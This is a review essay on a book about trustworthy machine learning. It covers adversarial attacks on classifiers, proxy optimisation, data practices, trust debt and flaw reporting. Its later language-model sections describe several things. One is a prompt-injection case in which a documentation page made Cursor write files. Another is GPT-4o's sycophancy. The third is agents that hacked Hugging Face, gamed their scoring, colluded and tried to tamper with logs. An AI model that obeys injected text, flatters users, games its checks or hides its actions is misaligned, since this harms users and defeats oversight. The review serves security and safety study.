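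Pruksachatkun and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 16 photographs. They attacked five of the photographs for 40 steps each and measured the change by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. The beagle, which the model had labelled with a confidence of 0.53, needed the least change, and the koala, labelled with a confidence of 0.99, needed the most. They conclude that images that are harder for the model to classify are easier to attack.

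That is plausible, since a low-confidence image is often close to the boundary between two labels. If confidence made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance (1/5 × 1/4) that the least confident of five images would need the smallest change and the most confident the largest. But five images, one model and one attack are not enough to establish a general rule. The attack can also keep shrinking the change after step 40, so the ranking may partly reflect how quickly the attack progresses on each image. The chapter also claims that low-confidence images end up with wrong labels that are more similar to the original ones, based on the same five photographs. In its example, the beagle became a bluetick, another dog with a similarly shaped face.

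Pruksachatkun and colleagues ask readers what is odd about two of the other photographs, a malamute and a marmoset. The answer seems to be that the model had mislabelled both before any attack, as a husky and a titi monkey. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the model's label, so here it could succeed by correcting the label. Anyone who measures robustness this way should first remove the images the model already gets wrong.

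The other attack lays nearly transparent text over a photograph and tries different positions until the label changes. It needs no gradients and, with free online tools, no programming. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found versions of the beagle picture that look the same to a person but get a different label, and they say the search takes only seconds. This shows that an attacker doesn't need expertise, but one success doesn't show how often the attack works, especially since the beagle was also the easiest of the five photographs to attack with HopSkipJump.

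### Does every proxy fail if you optimise it too much?

The chapter opens with a broader argument about training goals. Engineers want a model that can tell any cat from any dog, but they can only train it to make few errors on a limited set of photographs, which is a proxy for the real goal. Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that optimising a proxy too much can make a model worse at the real goal, and that safety researchers have shown this applies to "every single proxy measure ever". They cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which proves a narrower result.

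In their model, a person cares about several things, and a machine optimises a proxy that leaves out at least one of them. Let s be a state of the world, U(s) its value to the person, and C(s) ≤ 0 the condition that the state is possible. The theorem has two main conditions:

- For every level of value u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
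- At least one of the things the proxy leaves out can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy indefinitely leaves the person worse off than at the start, whatever method the machine uses. If the omitted thing can fall without limit, the person's welfare can too.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and adds up the four scores. Attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can't total more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the machine optimises only the first two:

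| Limit on the other two scores | Final scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| They can fall to 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| They can't fall below 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| They must stay at 6 | 3.7, 3.7, 6, 6 | 19.5 |

Only the first case leaves the designer worse off. In the second, the floor is too high for the theorem to apply. The third illustrates another result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If the machine leaves the omitted things unchanged and the proxy values the rest correctly, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They add that this is hard to achieve in practice, because nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone.

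The theorem also doesn't apply to the chapter's own example, a classifier that memorises its training photographs. The classifier does badly on new photographs because it has learned accidental details, not because its training took resources from another goal. The advice to watch for early signs of over-optimisation is still good, and the usual way to follow it is to test the model regularly on photographs it hasn't trained on.

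### Making models more robust

The remedies get a short survey without code:

- **Data augmentation** adds more varied examples to the training data, especially of kinds that are rare in it.
- **Regularisation** changes the training so that the model relies less on narrow clues. One method, HiddenCut, hides the model's internal information about several neighbouring words at once, which forces it to use the rest of the sentence.
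- **Adversarial training** creates inputs that fool the model and trains it on them with the correct labels. Engineers can repeat this, finding new attacks after each round.

Adversarial training can work well against the kind of attack it uses. Yoo and Qi collected altered reviews, all of which had fooled an ordinary BERT model. After adversarial training with A2T, BERT classified more than 70% of them correctly in both a film-review dataset and a business-review dataset. The training sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary text too. However, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes adversarial training as the standard defence but notes that it often lowers classifiers' accuracy on unaltered inputs.

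Even the best image classifiers remain vulnerable to attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four adversarially trained classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The strongest labelled 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but 62.3% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The accuracy of the weakest fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

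Reznik and colleagues also generated 1,008 images that pairs of these models classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people only about half the time on the images that involved it. The design produces that average, because anyone who chose one model's label rejected the other's. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. Those models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. A model can therefore resist tiny changes to pixels and still classify some images differently from people.

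Pruksachatkun and colleagues warn that training on some types of noise doesn't prepare a model for others. They say the research in the chapter makes this clear, although none of the chapter's examples tests it. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested it on filters for text-message spam in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. Adversarial training protected the filters well against changes similar to those in training, but much less well against a different kind, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters. Combining several different models helped, especially when the system blocked a message even if only a minority of them classified it as spam. However, the system also blocked more legitimate messages, which is a serious problem if those include a bank's login codes. An engineer who uses adversarial training should therefore leave at least one kind of change out of the training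 data and test the model on it.

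## What does the book offer on security, safety and large language models?

The tests in Chapter 4 cover one model at a time, so they miss many of the problems that can arise around a model. A company might collect data without permission, launch before deciding how fair the model must be, or find a flaw and tell nobody. Chapters 5, 7 and 8 deal with these problems, and their advice on keeping records is still useful. The book offers much less on today's large language models. Its table of contents has no heading for prompt injection, training on human preferences or agents that act on their own.

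### Collecting real data and making artificial data

In the freely readable opening of Chapter 5, "Secure and Trustworthy Data Generation", Pruksachatkun and colleagues argue that for many teams a lack of data is a bigger obstacle than the size of their models. They cite a 2020 OpenAI paper on language models as concluding that making a model larger was enough to make it more capable on a given dataset, and a 2022 DeepMind paper as showing that the dataset has to grow too. This is unfair to OpenAI's researchers, who said that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data, while DeepMind's researchers put the figure at eight times as much.

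The data also has to be representative, and the company has to obtain and store it properly. Pruksachatkun and colleagues give three examples of failure: unsecured storage on Amazon's cloud, badly stored medical data, and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that scraped photographs from social media. The first two are security failures, but better security would not have fixed the third, because Clearview did not have permission to use the photographs.

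One heading in the chapter is on sampling. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a rare condition. A random sample of 1,000 patients will include only about 20 of them, too few to show how often a model gets them wrong. An engineer can collect data on 200 more patients with the condition, then give that group less weight when calculating the model's overall accuracy.

The second half of Chapter 5 covers synthetic data. O'Reilly's *Chapter 10. Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, from a later guide to differential privacy, defines this as data that algorithms generate to match sensitive real data closely while protecting privacy. Chapter 5 uses the term more broadly. One of its notebooks uses the 3D program Blender, which can produce pictures with exact labels because it stores the position of every object. Another uses fractals, shapes that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. A model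 can learn to recognise edges and patterns from millions of computed fractals before it is trained on real photographs, and using fractals requires no one's consent.

Synthetic records based on real people are riskier. O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Synthetic Data Generation Tools* lists several tools that use a pair of neural networks, one to generate records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. If the first network imitates a hospital's records too closely, it may reproduce the record of the only 97-year-old with a particular disease. The appendix includes CTGAN, which produces realistic tables, and DataSynthesizer, which adds differential privacy. Neither can supply what the original data lacks. For example, a generator trained on hospital records that include no pregnant patients has no basis for producing realistic records of them.

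### Trade-offs and trust debt

Pruksachatkun and colleagues open Chapter 7 by admitting that engineers don't always know which fairness measure to use or how robust a model needs to be. Both depend partly on budgets, on how much usefulness a company will give up for trust, and on what other people in the organisation want. They add that engineers may not have to make all these decisions, and perhaps shouldn't. This is good advice, because a lender that chooses between equal approval rates and equal error rates is deciding who will be hurt by its mistakes. The person responsible for lending policy should make that choice, after the engineer has explained the drawbacks of each option.

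The accuracy lost to privacy protections is often uncertain, and the chapter's notebook on bootstrap confidence intervals helps estimate that uncertainty. Suppose a private version of a model gets 90% of 200 test cases right and the ordinary version gets 92%. To see how far off the 90% could be, an engineer draws 200 cases at random from the same 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the scores run from about 86% to 94%. So this test doesn't establish that privacy lowers accuracy by two points. The real loss could be zero or considerably more than two points.

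Improving one kind of trust can also damage another. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a position paper, describes how each of the ten pairs among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement can conflict. It concludes that researchers should stop improving one or two of these in isolation. Pruksachatkun and colleagues discuss one of these conflicts, between explainability and privacy, but giving each goal a separate chapter makes the other conflicts easy to miss.

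The publisher's description says the book teaches readers to manage "trust debt". The free preview of Chapter 7 ends before the section on it, so the book's own definition isn't public, but the term's similarity to technical debt suggests what it means. *Technical Debt*, a teaching text from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a team that builds delivery robots and copies each new model onto them by hand. The team avoids the work of building an automated system, but every later update takes longer. Trust debt would work similarly. A bank that launches a lending model without recording where its data came from saves a few weeks. When a rejected applicant complains two years later, the staff who knew the data's source may have left, and other systems may depend on the model.

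*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reprints a diagram from the book to show which technical and non-technical parts of a machine-learning system can raise questions of trust. The paper compares AI failures with technical debt because both can start outside the code. AI failures can start with decisions that people make before writing any code.

The comparison with debt should help an engineer persuade a manager, who knows that borrowing costs money. It is misleading in one way, because a company usually repays its own loans, while the harm from its trust debt may fall on rejected applicants. Researchers now write about the related idea of "ethical debt", which *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) ranks 18th among at least 25 kinds of debt. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) extends the broader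 idea of technical debt to AI agents.

### Following a flaw into the public record

Pruksachatkun and colleagues wrote Chapter 8 for managers as well as engineers, and it ends with an example of building a recommender system. Most of the chapter's tools are ways to record information for other people to use. In the table, the first three descriptions are based on the papers that proposed each document. The descriptions of MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database are based on *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which Majumdar founded.

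| Tool | What it records |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how people collected a dataset, what is in it, and which uses suit it |
| Model card | What a model is for, how well it works for different groups, and when not to use it |
| DAG card | The steps of a pipeline and how they connect |
| MITRE ATLAS | Ways to attack AI models on purpose, with case studies |
| AI Incident Database | Failures of AI systems that are already in use |
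| Bug bounty | Flaws that outsiders report in return for a reward |

Suppose a company sells a tool that uses an open language model to shortlist job applicants. The company offers a bounty, and an outsider tests the tool on 400 pairs of résumés. The résumés in each pair are identical except that one mentions a women's chess club. The tool treats both the same way in 332 pairs. In 50 pairs it shortlists only the résumé without the club, and in the other 18 it shortlists only the résumé with it. If the club made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

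The company pays the bounty, repeats the test and has a person review every rejection until it fixes the tool. According to the datasheet, the training examples came from firms that had hired few women, which may be the cause. The team adds the result to the model card to warn the next engineer. The case also belongs in the AI Incident Database if real applicants lost interviews, but not in ATLAS, because nobody attacked the tool.

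AVID could warn any other companies that built on the same language model. AVID's *Database* defines a report as one concrete occurrence of a failure, with evidence, and lists four types. A few strange résumés would be an "issue", and a qualitative judgement based on several incidents would be an "advisory". The 400 pairs are a "measurement" because they come with data and a metric, and the statistical test could make them a "detection". AVID can also group several reports of a recurring failure under one "vulnerability". It did this for gender bias in BERT, using two reports that measured the bias in different contexts with different data.

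### Language models and AI safety

The preface has sections headed "The Transformer Convergence", "An Explosion of Large and Highly Capable ML Models" and "AI Safety and Alignment". A transformer is the kind of neural network behind BERT, GPT-2 and most large language models since. Stamos's *AI Safety Part I* defines alignment as making sure that AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The free preview of the preface ends before the safety section, so the public can see only its heading. The book's only freely readable argument about AI safety is in Chapter 4, which claims that every proxy fails if a machine optimises it too much. That claim is overstated.

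Language models feature more in the exercises. Seven of the 19 accompanying notebooks use CLIP or language models such as BERT and GPT-2. In these exercises the model receives an input and returns an output for the engineer to study. Many of today's products also follow instructions and take actions, which creates problems that the exercises don't cover.

Since the book came out, Majumdar has studied prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's in the same form, so it may obey the attacker's. AVID lists a 2025 flaw in the coding assistant Cursor that let a malicious documentation page make the assistant write files on a user's computer. Chapter 4's tests are designed to find inputs that produce a wrong answer, whereas this attack produces a harmful action. A speaker at a 2025 AI Engineer conference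 recommended checking a system's inputs and outputs while it runs, as well as testing it beforehand, partly because injection techniques keep changing.

Training on human preferences usually means asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a second model to predict their choices, and then training the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This makes chatbots more helpful, but people sometimes prefer flattery to the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The GPT-4o update is a better example of a failing proxy than the classifier in Chapter 4.

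Agents are language models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR tests AI systems, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The report also classified incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by what it did to avoid detection.

A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose libraries the book's examples use. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried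 to tamper with logs.

In the book's main security examples, a person attacks a model or steals its data. Here the models were the attackers, and no outsider had altered their inputs. A model could pass every test in Chapter 4 and still behave like this. To prevent this, a company has to restrict what agents can reach, watch what they do, and be able to stop them.

### Practices that have spread

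Several of Chapter 8's practices have carried over to language models. NIST cites the original paper on datasheets in its guidance on managing AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards" with their main new models. These cards are much longer than the original model cards and include safety tests. Mozilla runs a bounty programme, 0DIN, for flaws in generative AI. The repository's extra notebook on loading saved models safely is still useful, since AVID's 2026 reports include several flaws that let a model file run an attacker's code.

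AVID has changed a great deal since it began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, which Majumdar called a small start in *Introducing AVID v0.1*. The first version sorted failures by whether they affected security, ethics or performance, and by the stage of development at which they arose. The OECD later added AVID to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, although a listing doesn't show that anyone uses it.

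Majumdar announced a rebuilt version of AVID in *What's New in AVID* in early 2026. It covers only general-purpose AI, including language models, the software around them, and agents. The rebuild added 277 reports, and users can now classify each one under ATLAS, their own company's scheme or a standard security score. Almost all early contributors disliked filling in the long form, so an AI tool now drafts a report from a web address. AVID has paused new vulnerability entries because researchers don't agree on what counts as an AI vulnerability.

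The 277 reports are less varied than a reader might expect from so many. The first 58 all describe published software flaws, many of them ordinary, such as missing permission checks. At least 51 others come from running one scanner, garak, on one Chinese model, Kimi K2. The older entries, including those on gender bias in BERT, now count as "legacy" records. AVID is more useful to an engineer checking a language model for known security flaws than to one checking whether it is fair.

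Majumdar's other extension of the book is about red teaming, which means looking for a system's weaknesses before attackers or users run into them. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced it to finding prompts that make a model misbehave. They want teams to examine the whole system as well, at seven stages from the first idea to retirement, and to include lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used. For the résumé tool, a team would first ask whether the company should automate shortlisting at all and, years later, what happens to the stored résumés when the company shuts the tool down.

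Majumdar and colleagues also recommend testing how agents behave together, because some failures appear only when agents interact. The Hugging Face break-in a year later, which involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, is a good example. But they argue from history and systems theory, and don't test whether broader red teams find more serious flaws. They acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is less predictable, and that engineers still have to build many of the necessary tools.

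Their most practical proposal is a centre that passes on reports of flaws, together with legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. Companies would subscribe to tags, such as the name of a model they use. The outsider who tested the résumé tool could then file one report, and every subscriber to the tag for the tool's language model would receive it.
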